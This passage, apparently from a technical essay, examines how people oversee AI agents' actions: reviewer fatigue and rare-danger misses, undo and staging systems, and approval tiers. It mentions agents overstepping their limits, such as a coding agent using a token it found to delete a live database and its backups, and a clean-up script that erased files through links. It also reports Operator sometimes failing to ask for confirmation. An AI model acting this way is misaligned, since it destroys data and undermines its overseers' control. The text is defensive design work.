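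In the same report, the veto version produced more catastrophic events, in which a drone destroyed a target it should have spared. These happened after headquarters had removed the target from the list and told the operator in a message with an audible alert. In a later paper, *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell suggest that the cause was automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's choice without looking for evidence against it. They argue that management by exception may be unsuitable where a wrong action has severe consequences, even if it improves performance overall.

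That advice is sensible, but the experiment gives it little support. Only three people used each version, and participants made eight wrongful strikes in total. The difference between versions was far from statistically significant (p = 0.878). People using the fully manual version also made more of these errors than those using the two intermediate versions, and automation bias cannot explain errors by people who armed and fired by hand.

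Workload had a clearer effect. Seven of the eight wrongful strikes happened in the busier sessions, a significant difference (p = 0.034). Each operator nominally had three chances to make this error in a busy session and two in a quiet one, so the error rate was about 19% in busy sessions and 4% in quiet ones. These percentages are rough because the actual number of chances depended on where the operators had sent their drones.

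Cummings and Mitchell describe two overloaded operators, each supervising four drones. One attended to only two drones at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six. Two people prove very little, but the comparison suggests that an overloaded reviewer could judge some requests properly and leave the rest waiting. This is safe only if waiting requests stay blocked.

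In another drone experiment, by Ruff and colleagues, one operator handled several simulated vehicles. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that management by consent had clear performance advantages over both manual control and management by exception. According to Cummings and Mitchell, however, a second study by Ruff's group found no difference.

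The disagreement with the MIT results may be smaller than it seems. The MIT version that came closest to consent recommended schedule changes and left the operator to make them. This is level 4 on the ten-step scale of automation that Cummings and Mitchell use, where the computer suggests one option. Ruff's consent condition was level 5, where the computer carries out its suggestion once the person agrees. The MIT version also performed badly because its forecasts of busy periods led operators to keep rescheduling, a problem that had little to do with consent. Neither line of work shows that consent or exception is safer in general, and none of these operators faced close to 300 requests an hour.

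### Rare dangers

Most of an agent's requests are harmless, and that alone makes the dangerous ones harder to catch. Psychologists have studied the problem in visual search, where people look for a target such as a knife in an X-ray image of a bag. Caruso, Fox and colleagues analysed 29 publications on it in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026). In this research, making targets rarer while keeping everything else the same has raised the share people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

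Other papers on visual search cite similar or higher figures. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate in one artificial baggage-screening task. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers missed 40% or more of targets in some experiments where at most one image in ten held a target. It also cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but these are the worst figures from real jobs, where factors other than rarity can also cause misses.

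Eye-tracking research suggests that people miss rare targets because they cut the search short. When targets are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. Looking away at the wrong moment is a less likely cause of misses in approval requests, which stay on the screen until someone answers them. Images in medical screening also stay in view until the expert chooses to move on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. Looking away could cause misses in older experiments on sustained attention, where the signal appeared briefly and vanished.

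They also demand stronger evidence before they report a target. Signal detection theory, which most of these studies use, separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from the amount of evidence the person requires. Suppose each request gives the reviewer an impression of danger that can be placed on a scale. Safe requests average 0 and dangerous ones average d′, and both vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer refuses every request above some threshold. If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, the threshold that leads to the fewest wrong answers is:

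threshold = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

If d′ is 2 and half of all requests are dangerous, the best threshold is 1, and the reviewer misses 16% of the dangerous ones. If instead only one in 60 of the file-store agent's deletions, or one an hour, would destroy something the company needs, the best threshold rises to about 3.04. The employee then misses 85% of the wrong deletions despite being just as able to recognise them. With the threshold kept at 1, the employee would catch 84% of them but would also refuse about nine safe deletions an hour. A reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore approve nearly everything.

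The formula treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If a missed danger is k times as bad as a needless refusal, the logarithm becomes ln((1 − p)/(kp)). With k = 59, the threshold for the file store returns to 1. Losing an important contract could easily be 59 times as bad for the company as a needless refusal. But the employee has to deal with the refusals, while the loss falls mainly on the company, so the employee's threshold may be much higher than the company would want. Anthropic's testers lost nothing if they missed a danger.

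In the search experiments, too, most of the change comes from the threshold and little from the ability to see the target, so telling people to be more observant is unlikely to help much. In one series of experiments, neither searching in pairs nor being forced to slow down helped, although Caruso and colleagues cite other work in which a forced delay reduced the effect.

This effect may not carry over to approval requests. In several tasks, including spotting road hazards and identifying abnormal blood cells, people's thresholds barely moved unless they learned after each answer whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks, people without feedback even began to put more items in the rare category. Reviewers of agent actions get lopsided feedback, because approvals are rarely followed by anything bad, while a needless refusal quickly becomes obvious when the agent gets stuck. This probably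 raises their threshold for refusing, but I know of no search experiment that reproduces this pattern of feedback.

### Telling the causes apart

Suppose an employee approves the deletion of a folder named "Contracts old", which turns out to hold the only copy of a current lease. If twelve other requests were waiting, the employee may have hurried. If the previous 59 deletions had all been fine, the employee may have needed a stronger sign of danger than the folder's name. After seven hours of reviewing, the employee may have been too tired to open the folder. Or the request may have shown only the name, in which case even a rested, unhurried and suspicious reviewer could have made the same mistake.

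The evidence is stronger for some of these causes than for others. Time pressure made trained pilots worse at the same kind of decision, and dozens of experiments support the effect of rarity. The silent defects show how much people miss when they do not know what to look for, even with time to think. The evidence for fatigue is weaker than the popularity of the term "approval fatigue" suggests. A tester who had answered 50 requests was more tired than one who had answered five, but had also seen 50 requests turn out to be harmless. Either the tiredness or the experience of harmless requests could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. To separate the two, researchers would have to vary the share of dangerous requests while keeping session length the same.

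The company needs to know why a review failed, because rest would help a tired employee but not one who can't tell from a folder's name what it contains. Reducing the number of requests relieves time pressure and fatigue, but it raises the share of requests that are dangerous only if the requests removed are less dangerous than those that remain.

We can roughly estimate how much a shorter queue might achieve by assuming that the employee catches wrong deletions at Anthropic's rates, 17% for the first 50 requests of the day and 5% after that, and returns to the higher rate each morning. At 60 deletions an hour, the workload that gave a comfortable utilisation of 0.5, the first 50 requests take 50 minutes. Over eight hours there are 480 requests and eight wrong deletions, of which the employee catches 0.5 on average, or about 6%.

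If only permanent deletions need approval, the employee gets 96 requests a day and does not reach the fiftieth until after four hours. With the same share of mistakes, 1.6 of these deletions are wrong each day. The employee catches 0.18 of them, or about 11%, which is nearly double the earlier rate, but the rest still go through. The other 6.4 wrong deletions no longer reach the employee, but the company can still recover those files from the recycle bin.

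## Making actions reversible or delaying their effect

Deletions that go to the recycle bin do not need prior approval, because someone can restore the files. Requiring approval holds up the work, and the reviewer has to predict what the action will do. If the company can undo the action, a reviewer can check the result later, at their own pace, while the agent keeps working. A company should therefore find out how many actions it can make reversible before it decides which ones need approval.

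Patil, Zhang and colleagues gave an early version of this argument in *GOEX* (2024). They call reviewing an action after it has run "post-facto validation" and argue that it is often much easier than judging code beforehand. A person who cannot spot a quoting mistake in a deletion command will notice an empty desktop. Other results are harder to notice, such as a single contract missing from a folder.

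Checking actions after they run doesn't prevent mistakes, so GoEX, software that Patil and colleagues built to run agents' actions, adds undo and damage confinement. Damage confinement limits what an agent can do where its actions can't be undone, for instance by letting it read email but not send any. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but refuse the agent access to their bank account. Saving a system's state after every action takes a lot of storage and computing, so Patil and colleagues also suggest grouping actions and saving the state only between groups.

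### Four classes of action

How much protection an action needs depends on what it would take to reverse it. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, divide agents' actions into four classes:

| Class | What undoing it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Opening a file |
| Exactly reversible | A second action that restores the earlier state | Renaming a file |
| Compensable | A second action that repairs most of the harm | Booking a ticket that the airline will cancel for a fee |
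| Irreversible | No repair exists, or it costs too much | Deleting the only copy of a file |

How reversible an action is depends on the system it runs in as well as the command. Deleting a file is exactly reversible if the store keeps a copy and irreversible if it does not. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction, but *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) calls it irreversible. A correction fixes a wrong meeting time but cannot undo the leak of a salary list. If an agent can send either kind of email, the company should treat all the agent's emails as irreversible.

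Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable model cannot make undoing easier, because the difficulty lies in what the agent has already done. Only changing the tools helps, such as by adding a cancel function or moving irreversible steps to the end of the job. They describe a task by its reversibility ratio, the share of its *tools* that fall into the first two classes, and use it to derive a minimum number of actions that will be hard to undo.

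That derivation works only if the agent uses all its tools about equally often. The file-store agent has four kinds of operation (read, edit, recycle and delete permanently), and three of them are harmless or reversible, so the ratio is 0.75. The formula would then predict at least 300 harmful and irreversible actions an hour, but the agent takes 12. A company should instead calculate the ratio from how often the agent takes each kind of action.

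A simple approach would be to refuse every irreversible action. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. Before a call runs, the software uses a handwritten list of which tools reverse which others to look for a sequence of steps that would undo it. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and gives the whole sequence the lowest of these scores, since one irreversible step is enough to prevent a full recovery. It refuses any call that scores below 0.8.

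On simulated airline tasks, this raised the average task score of four of the six models by 0.11 to 0.18 points. But scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type, and the stronger models often did worse. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't count any harm the refusals prevented. They do suggest that refusing irreversible steps hinders task completion when the job requires them, which is a reason to change how those steps work instead.

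### Keeping the old state

A snapshot is a copy of a system at one moment. The company takes one before the agent starts and restores it if the result is bad. Version history does the same for single files by keeping the earlier version each time a file changes.

Undoing an agent's changes requires restoring both the files and the agent's record of what it did. Restoring only the files leaves the agent working with folders that no longer exist, while restoring only the record may lead it to repeat actions it has already taken. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that restores both from the same checkpoint and carries over information from the failed attempt for the agent to use when it tries again.

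Recoverable deletion keeps the old state of one item. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies it in a system of agents that repairs failures in cloud services. The system requires every action to have a matching undo, and it either rejects actions that have none or converts them into recoverable ones. For example, a command to delete a file instead moves it to a backup volume. Patil and colleagues similarly propose keeping a local copy of an email before deleting it from a service that offers no undo.

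The company could set up the file store to move files to a holding area instead of permanently deleting them. The agent's account must not have permission to empty that area, or the agent could still erase the files.

### Holding effects back

Keeping a copy does not help with a message, because the harm happens on the recipient's side. *GOEX* notes that nobody can unsend an email once some time has passed. A company can make sending temporarily reversible by delaying each email, so that the sender can cancel it before it goes out. The delay also makes every correct message arrive late.

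Staging an effect is more general, because the system can hold a prepared change until someone approves it, a condition is met or a delay runs out. Atomix, a system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, combines staging with ordinary undo. In their example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. The bookings go through immediately because Atomix can cancel them later. Atomix holds the email and notifies the agent that the email is queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

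The researchers tested this on a real mail endpoint, using emails that should not have been sent because something else in the task had failed or changed. They tried 500 with each method. With no protection, all 500 were sent. A system that only repaired damage afterwards sent 400. One that returned to a checkpoint and tried again sent 200, because some of the repeated calls sent the email anyway. Atomix sent none, and it still delivered all 500 emails in a matching set that should have gone out.

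Two older techniques also scored zero once they were set up to hold email, so the result comes from holding the message, not from Atomix in particular. Holding also depends on classifying the email correctly. When the email was deliberately misclassified, Atomix released 300 of the 500.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) proposes a gate that does not rely on rollback, because many gated actions, such as sending an email or taking a payment, cannot be rolled back.

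### Undoing several actions in order

An agent's mistake often consists of many actions, and undoing them in the wrong order can make things worse. Suppose the file-store agent creates a folder called "Archive", moves thirty files into it and sends their original folder to the recycle bin. If the company removes "Archive" first, it also removes the thirty files. The company has to restore the original folder, move the files back and only then remove "Archive".

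Database researchers have a standard method for this, the saga pattern, which Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem introduced in 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted it for groups of agents. It divides a long job into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and gives each one a compensating action C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes. If step Tⱼ fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, latest first:

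Cⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₂, …, C₁

SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which. After a failure, it can use these records to identify which steps to reverse. For example, if a flight is cancelled, it can identify the hotel booking for the same trip.

STRATUS records each action on a stack, along with the earlier state of whatever the action changed. Before a repair, the system calculates a weighted total of the cloud service's alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. It then runs at most 20 commands and calculates the total again. It keeps the changes unless the total has risen, in which case it undoes them, starting with the newest. In one illustration, a faulty update raises the total from 15 to 30, and undoing it brings the total back to 15.

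Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that under this rule the service never ends up worse than it began. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly and that only one agent makes changes at a time. They acknowledge that perfect undo is still hard to achieve in real cloud systems. The second assumption fails whenever an employee saves a document to a shared file store while the agent is working.

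An agent does not always need to undo everything. Zhai and colleagues studied what it should do when a user changes the instructions partway through a task. Their method rewinds to just before the first compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and keeps all earlier work. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as starting from scratch, and the agent discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

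### When a change becomes final

Snapshots, held messages and compensating actions all leave a question of timing: when does the system stop protecting the old state and let the new one stand? Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, answer it with a rule for a whole task. Their system, Cordon, treats all the actions in a task as one transaction, a unit that either takes effect or leaves no trace. While the agent works, its file changes go into a shadow copy that only the agent sees, and its messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. The changes may become final, or "commit", only under three conditions:

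commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) and staged(E) and recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, and C is the set of current limits on it, which are the user's intent, the agent's authority and the company's policy. E is the set of outside effects, and W and D are the files the agent has written and deleted. For the transaction to pass the check, the changes must be valid, the outside effects must still be waiting, and the system must still be able to restore the local files. If it fails, Cordon discards the shadow copy and blocks the outbox.

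Staging a command's changes makes it possible to check their combined result before any of them take effect. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside the folder where the agent had permission to work, so a check on location alone could have allowed it. Cordon listed the files that the command would delete, found more than its policy allowed and cancelled all the deletions. The clean-up script in the Claude Code case was also a single action. A staged list would have shown tens of thousands of deletions in advance, if the shadow copy covered the live project behind the links.

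The team ran 45 risky workflows. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in every one. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the team built the workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so this result shows that the rules work as designed and is weaker evidence about risks they don't cover. Staging gives a reviewer or an automated check more time and a fuller view of a change, but one of them still has to recognise that the change is wrong.

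In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memory or other state between tasks. Only 27 exposed any rollback mechanism, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. The 27 cover three kinds of rollback: correcting the agent's own records, reversing a half-finished job and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last kind rarer still.

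The survey counts research, not products, and a company's file store may keep old versions of files even if the agent doesn't know about them. But the software that enforces the company's rules may have no way to use those versions. Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that existing policy engines return only "allow" or "deny", and proposes six more responses, including rollback, pausing and escalating to a person.

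### Where undo fails

Other people can act on a change before anyone reverses it. Atomix lets reversible actions take effect immediately, so a hotel sees a booking that the system may cancel a minute later. If the file-store agent replaces a price list with an old draft, a colleague may quote the old prices to a customer, and restoring the right list does not withdraw the quote. Similarly, a recipient may read a message before its correction arrives.

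Later work may also build on the mistake. If the company restores the whole store to Monday's snapshot, it loses everything its staff have saved since. Restoring only the files the agent touched is safer, but someone may have edited those too, and then a person has to choose a version or merge them. These conflicts accumulate the longer a mistake stands, so an undo that takes a minute on the first day may take an afternoon in the fourth week.

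Sometimes the company cannot tell whether there is anything to undo. Suppose the agent asks a server to send a message and never gets a reply. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain that the action may have failed, succeeded or still be on its way. Checking with the server does not always resolve this, because the server may correctly report that nothing has happened just before the original request arrives. A compensating action can also time out, which leaves two uncertain outcomes.

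Agents often respond to such faults by trying again. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, simply retrying after a lost reply duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In the LIMBO benchmark, leading models repeated a change that was already under way or had arrived twice in 56% to 74% of episodes. *UndoBench* (2026) tests recovery from faults separately from the ability to do the job, using 36 workflows from eight areas of business.

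An idempotency key greatly reduces this problem. It is a unique label on each request that lets the receiving service recognise and ignore repeats. In LIMBO, putting a key on every change cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. However, the service has to support keys, and they can expire. When there is no evidence of whether an interrupted action took effect, *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) marks its outcome as unknown and does not repeat it automatically.

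Better planning cannot always settle whether a task is complete. In one set of 37 simulated cases, Zhu and colleagues gave their recovery software a list of every way the service might behave. Four strategies each confirmed that the task was complete in 28 cases. An agent should hand unconfirmed cases like the rest to a person, with a record of what it tried.

A backup is useful only if the action that destroys the original cannot also destroy the backup. At PocketOS, one call removed the database and the backups stored beside it. The company should keep its holding area under a separate account and occasionally restore a file from it to check that the undo works.

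### How long the undo window must last

The undo window is the time during which someone can still cancel or reverse an action. It has to satisfy a simple rule:

undo window > time to notice the error + time to restore

The delay should allow for the longest time a reviewer might plausibly take to notice an action, not the average time. If an employee checks delayed emails once an hour, a ten-minute delay means most will be sent before the employee sees them. The delay has to be at least an hour plus the time needed to read and cancel an email.

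A fast agent can also shorten the undo window without anyone changing a setting, because some storage systems keep a fixed number of old versions instead of keeping them for a fixed time. If a system keeps 100 versions of a file and an agent saves that file every three seconds, the last good version disappears after five minutes.

The agent makes 12 permanent deletions an hour in the file store. Suppose the company replaces ten of them with moves to a holding area that keeps files for 30 days. The other two are of files it has promised to erase at once, so they still need approval beforehand and perhaps a limit on their number. An employee audits the holding area once a week, so a file deleted just after an audit waits seven days for the next one. If the audit takes half a day and restoring a file takes an hour, the holding area must keep files for at least a little over seven and a half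 days.

A 30-day recovery window is ample for weekly audits. If a file is deleted just after one audit and the employee misses the next three, the fourth falls on day 28, which leaves two days to restore the file. A seven-day window would be too short because the file would be permanently deleted just as the next audit began. Thirty days would also be too short if audits happened only every three months.

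In a 40-hour week, the agent moves 400 files to the holding area. Checking them at 30 seconds each takes three hours and 20 minutes, and the employee can do this at any time without delaying the agent. Only two deletions an hour still wait for approval, which takes the employee one minute per hour.

How much this reduces losses depends on whether anyone notices the mistakes. With all 12 deletions permanent and the catch rates from the previous section, the company loses about 7.1 needed files a week. After the change, about 1.1 a week still slip through among the permanent deletions, and about 6.7 wrongly deleted files go to the holding area. If people notice a share *q* of those in time, the weekly loss is:

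1.1 + 6.7 × (1 − q)

If the audit catches only 17%, the rate of Anthropic's fresher testers, the company still loses 6.6 files a week, which is almost no improvement. If people notice 80%, it loses 2.4. The higher rate is possible because a colleague who looks for a missing file will also ask where it went. The employee can also take more time over each file and check whether another copy exists, since no work is held up in the meantime.

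A 30-day holding period for deleted files works least well for files that people rarely open. Nobody may look for an insurance policy until it comes up for renewal, long after the 30 days have passed. Keeping deleted files for a little over a year would protect most documents that are needed once a year, but the holding area would contain more than 20,000 files at a time instead of about 1,700.

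## Sorting actions by how much approval they need

The company has made ten of the agent's twelve hourly permanent deletions recoverable, but the agent still takes 1,200 actions an hour and the employee can review only 120. With staged approval, the company decides in advance which actions the employee reviews. It sorts everything the agent can do into approval tiers, each made up of actions that need the same degree of approval. Software then looks up each action's tier before letting it run.

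The first step is to list every action the agent's tools and account permit, including those the job doesn't require. The coding agent at PocketOS had no reason to delete a live storage volume, but the token it found allowed it to.

For each action, the company then asks whether someone could undo it, how much harm it could do, whom it would affect and where it runs. Reversibility usually matters most, but it can mislead on its own. Anyone can undo a shared template's new name in a second, but until someone does, forty colleagues may be unable to find the template. Permanently deleting a file from a disposable test copy is irreversible but harms nobody.

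The answers point to a tier. If undoing the action is cheap and someone would notice a mistake in time, the action can run. Otherwise, the size of the harm and the people affected decide whether it needs one approval, a stronger approval or a ban. Most schemes use some or all of these five tiers:

| Tier | What the software does | Typical action |
|---|---|---|
| Run and log | Runs the action and records it for a later audit | Opening a file |
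| Run and notify | Runs the action and tells the reviewer, without waiting | Saving an email as a draft |
| Hold for one approval | Waits until one reviewer allows it | Sending an email to a customer |
| Hold for stronger approval | Waits for a second person, a more senior one or a fresh login | Deleting a department's archive |
| Forbid | Refuses, whatever anyone answers | Emptying the backup store |

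*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a common version with only the first three. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that administrators of the coding tool Cursor can choose to allow an action, warn about it, require a stronger check or deny it. Its survey of 15 agent systems found that most ask about every command or every call to an outside service instead of sorting actions this way.

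The order in which software applies the rules also matters. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026), the software applies bans first, then the rules that let actions run, and sends whatever is left to a person. A broad permission to delete old files therefore cannot override a ban on touching backups, and an action nobody foresaw waits for a reviewer. Sorting actions into broad classes delays safe ones, but very narrow classes take constant work to maintain.

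### One action in three environments

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) sets out detailed tiers for agents that manage Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. The tier depends on the kind of action and on whether it runs in development (where programmers try things out), staging (where they rehearse changes) or production (which serves real users).

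| Kind of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe (read logs or settings) | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Propose (draft a change) | Runs | Runs | Runs, but a person must merge the draft |
| Act (change something directly) | Runs | Runs and notifies | Needs approval |
| Destroy (delete) | Needs approval | Needs approval | Refused |

Restarting a program is an "act". In development, the agent restarts the program without asking. In staging, it restarts the program and tells someone, and in production an engineer must approve the restart first. The command is the same each time, but a bad restart in production can interrupt a service that customers are using.

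In production, the Kubernetes server itself rejects deletions. This ban would hold even if the agent obtained a stolen token and bypassed the software that normally checks its calls. The agent can still propose the deletion as a change for a person to review and merge. Podala Narasimha recommends offering a "propose" option for every action that changes something directly. This gives the agent a legitimate way to finish its job, but the reviewer still has to read the proposals, so an agent that makes 300 an hour creates the same queue as before.

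The sample rules published with the table do not fully match it. One set allows restarts, after approval, only in areas whose names begin with "prod-", so a restart in development would fail. Another refuses every deletion of a running program by an agent, even in development, where the table allows it with approval. Podala Narasimha offers the rules as illustrations, and in both cases they are stricter than the table. In a real company, the rules could just as easily be too permissive. Someone should try each kind of action in each environment, using harmless targets, to check that the software follows the table. Podala Narasimha supports the design with argument and reports no measurements.

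### Confirm, watch or refuse

According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), OpenAI used three levels of protection for Operator, its web-browsing agent, and sorted tasks and actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. Operator asked for confirmation before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On sensitive sites such as email services, it ran in "watch mode" and paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page. It refused some tasks outright, including banking transactions and buying or selling stocks.

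Watch mode doesn't fit neatly into the five tiers because it requires a person to be present rather than to give an answer. It suits an agent that clicks through web pages slowly enough for someone to follow. It would not help with the file-store agent, which is far too fast to watch.

Before adding these protections, OpenAI ran the agent on 100 typical tasks and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were at least partly impossible to undo or could have had serious consequences. In one, Operator emailed the wrong person, and in another it put a medication reminder on the wrong day. Calendar entries are easy to change, so a scheme that sorted actions only by type would probably have let the agent set the reminder without approval. But the user has to notice the mistake before missing a dose.

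In a test of 607 tasks, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from mistakes by about 90%. Because the two figures are so close, the estimate seems to depend on users catching nearly every mistake they see, which is doubtful given the evidence on real reviewers.

Operator asked for confirmation because OpenAI had trained it to, so the confirmation step didn't stop the action in the remaining 8% of cases, when Operator failed to ask. Refusals also depended on training, and Operator refused 94% of the tasks it was meant to refuse. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that Operator's successor asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, and in between 99.9% and 100% for the most critical kinds, such as payments. But the successor refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks,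 such as transfers between accounts, while the two versions of Operator had refused 92% and 98%. That rate is too low for the "forbid" tier, because it lets through one task in nine.

In its current guidance for GPT-6 models, OpenAI tells developers to build controls into their application and the environment where the agent runs, as well as into the model's instructions. It calls for confirmation of purchases, destructive changes and data transmission, and it counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmission. An agent can therefore leak data before anyone presses "send", so requiring approval only for the final click would be too late.

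### Actions that cannot wait for approval

Some actions are useful only if they happen within seconds. Suppose the file-store agent notices that a faulty backup program is overwriting ten files a second. In the 30 seconds the employee needs to review a request to stop it, the program overwrites another 300.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes an "action envelope" for such cases, which is a set of actions that an accountable person authorises in advance, with limits on them. The machine takes actions inside the envelope at full speed, and people audit them afterwards. Any other action has to wait for approval, and if it can't wait, the machine may not take it.

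The envelope might let the agent pause the backup program for up to 15 minutes, after which the program restarts by itself. The agent would have to tell the employee about the pause at once. Uninstalling the program would stay outside the envelope. The pause could delay a genuine backup, but by no more than 15 minutes.

Ghanem uses five criteria to decide which actions belong in an envelope: how much harm the action could do, whether anyone can reverse it, whether a competent person has time to review it, whether an independent check, such as a fixed test, can confirm that it was right, and whether an attacker could influence the information behind it. For example, cutting a live server off from the network may go inside the envelope if the company has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise, someone has to approve it each time.

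Ghanem's definition requires actions inside the envelope to be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate, but the rules also allow urgent actions that are hard to reverse, as long as there is an independent check. The definition is safer to follow, because the organisation can't undo an irreversible action that wrongly passes the check.

Ghanem lets only people change the envelope. Otherwise the agent could approve its own exceptions, and the accountable person would be answering for limits that someone or something else had changed.

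### When users write their own rules

A company can appoint someone to set tiers, but people who use agents at home usually have to do it themselves. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well that works. Yan preregistered the study, fixing the measures and analysis before collecting data. After exclusions, 113 of 121 complete submissions remained. The participants were US residents who did not work in software.

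Each participant supervised an imaginary assistant through the same 18 actions, which covered email, a trip to the airport and the evening after it. Eleven actions were needed for the day's stated goals. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user asked for. They included buying travel insurance, reading bank transactions and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

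One group approved or refused all 18 actions. For a second group, an AI model had already allowed eight and escalated the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

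| | Approve everything | AI model reviews first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of requests | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, participants who wrote them blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who had to approve everything. They also blocked about 14.5 points less than the group with the AI model, but that difference was no longer statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time either, once Yan counted the time spent setting them.

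Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most rules still left the decision to them when the action came up. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Among participants asked to approve every action, 35% approved the request to delete the timesheet, compared with 59% of the rule-writers who saw the same request.

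Rule-writers who chose "never" for a category saw no requests about it, so those who did see requests may already have been more permissive. That cannot explain the whole difference, because rule-writers approved more cases of overreach on average than the group that reviewed every action (3.8 each against 2.8), even though they saw fewer requests about such actions (5.7 against 7). Perhaps choosing "ask" made a later request feel like something they had already half agreed to, but the study was not designed to test that.

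Yan first assigned people to groups at random, then recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers separately to even out the numbers. The result was similar without those 19 (a gap of 25 points from the first group), but that comparison included only 16 people with rules. The session was a simulation of about 11 minutes, with no real money or files at stake. "Overreach" also included some actions that people may have welcomed. For example, 30 of the 34 people in the group asked to approve every action let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight.

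Still, the study is a reason not to use "hold for one approval" as a safe default for anything doubtful, because that tier protects only if the reviewer refuses actions that overreach. Every private-data action in the study was overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without hindering the job, but 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". They could not know in advance what the assistant would try, whereas a company that has listed its agent's actions can decide on more of them beforehand.

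Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so a company will learn little about how much its reviewers catch by asking whether they feel in control.

### How tiers go wrong

The most basic mistake is to assign a tier to a command without looking at the details the agent fills in. Setting the number of running copies of a program to five is routine in Kubernetes, but setting it to zero shuts the program down. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) makes the same point about a bulk delete, which is far more dangerous without a filter than with a narrow one. The paper assigns risk levels to the whole call, meaning the tool together with those details. Podala Narasimha's rules likewise allow scaling in production with approval but never allow scaling to zero.

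The software also has to identify the actual target of an action. A folder name would not have revealed the 614 links in the Claude Code case, so the software should follow links to the files themselves. It should identify the live system by something more reliable than a name, such as the account that owns it. When it cannot identify the target, it should use the strictest tier that could apply.

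Labels also go out of date. A tool may gain new functions after an update, or a team may start keeping real work in a folder that was once labelled as disposable. Podala Narasimha's design stores a digital fingerprint of each tool's description when the company approves it. If the description changes, the software blocks the tool until someone reviews it again. This check misses a tool whose behaviour changes while its description stays the same, so for tools that run on the company's own servers, the design also fixes the exact software version. Labels on folders need a review date and an owner, because a fingerprint can't detect a change in how people use a folder.

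Some labels are wrong from the start. Yan built software in which an AI model assigns each tool to categories from its name, description and expected inputs. In a simulation with "never" rules, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the blocked category. Sending uncertain cases to a person cut this to 11%. The model was also inconsistent. When it classified ten deliberately difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels from one run to another. A wrong label affects every use of the tool, so if the file store's permanent-delete function were mislabeled, all 80 permanent deletions in a 40-hour week would run without approval. A person should therefore check the label of any tool that can delete, pay or send.

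Even with correct labels, users may loosen the rules to save time. OpenAI's *Computer Use* says that its coding agent, Codex, asks before using an application on the user's computer and offers an "Always allow" button. Someone who presses it so that Codex can look up one message also lets Codex use the email program for later tasks, though Codex may still ask before sensitive actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that software could learn from a user's habits, for example by no longer asking about web searches if the user always approves them. That is reasonable for searches, but if it also applied to deletions, a tired reviewer who approved everything would gradually teach the software to delete without asking.

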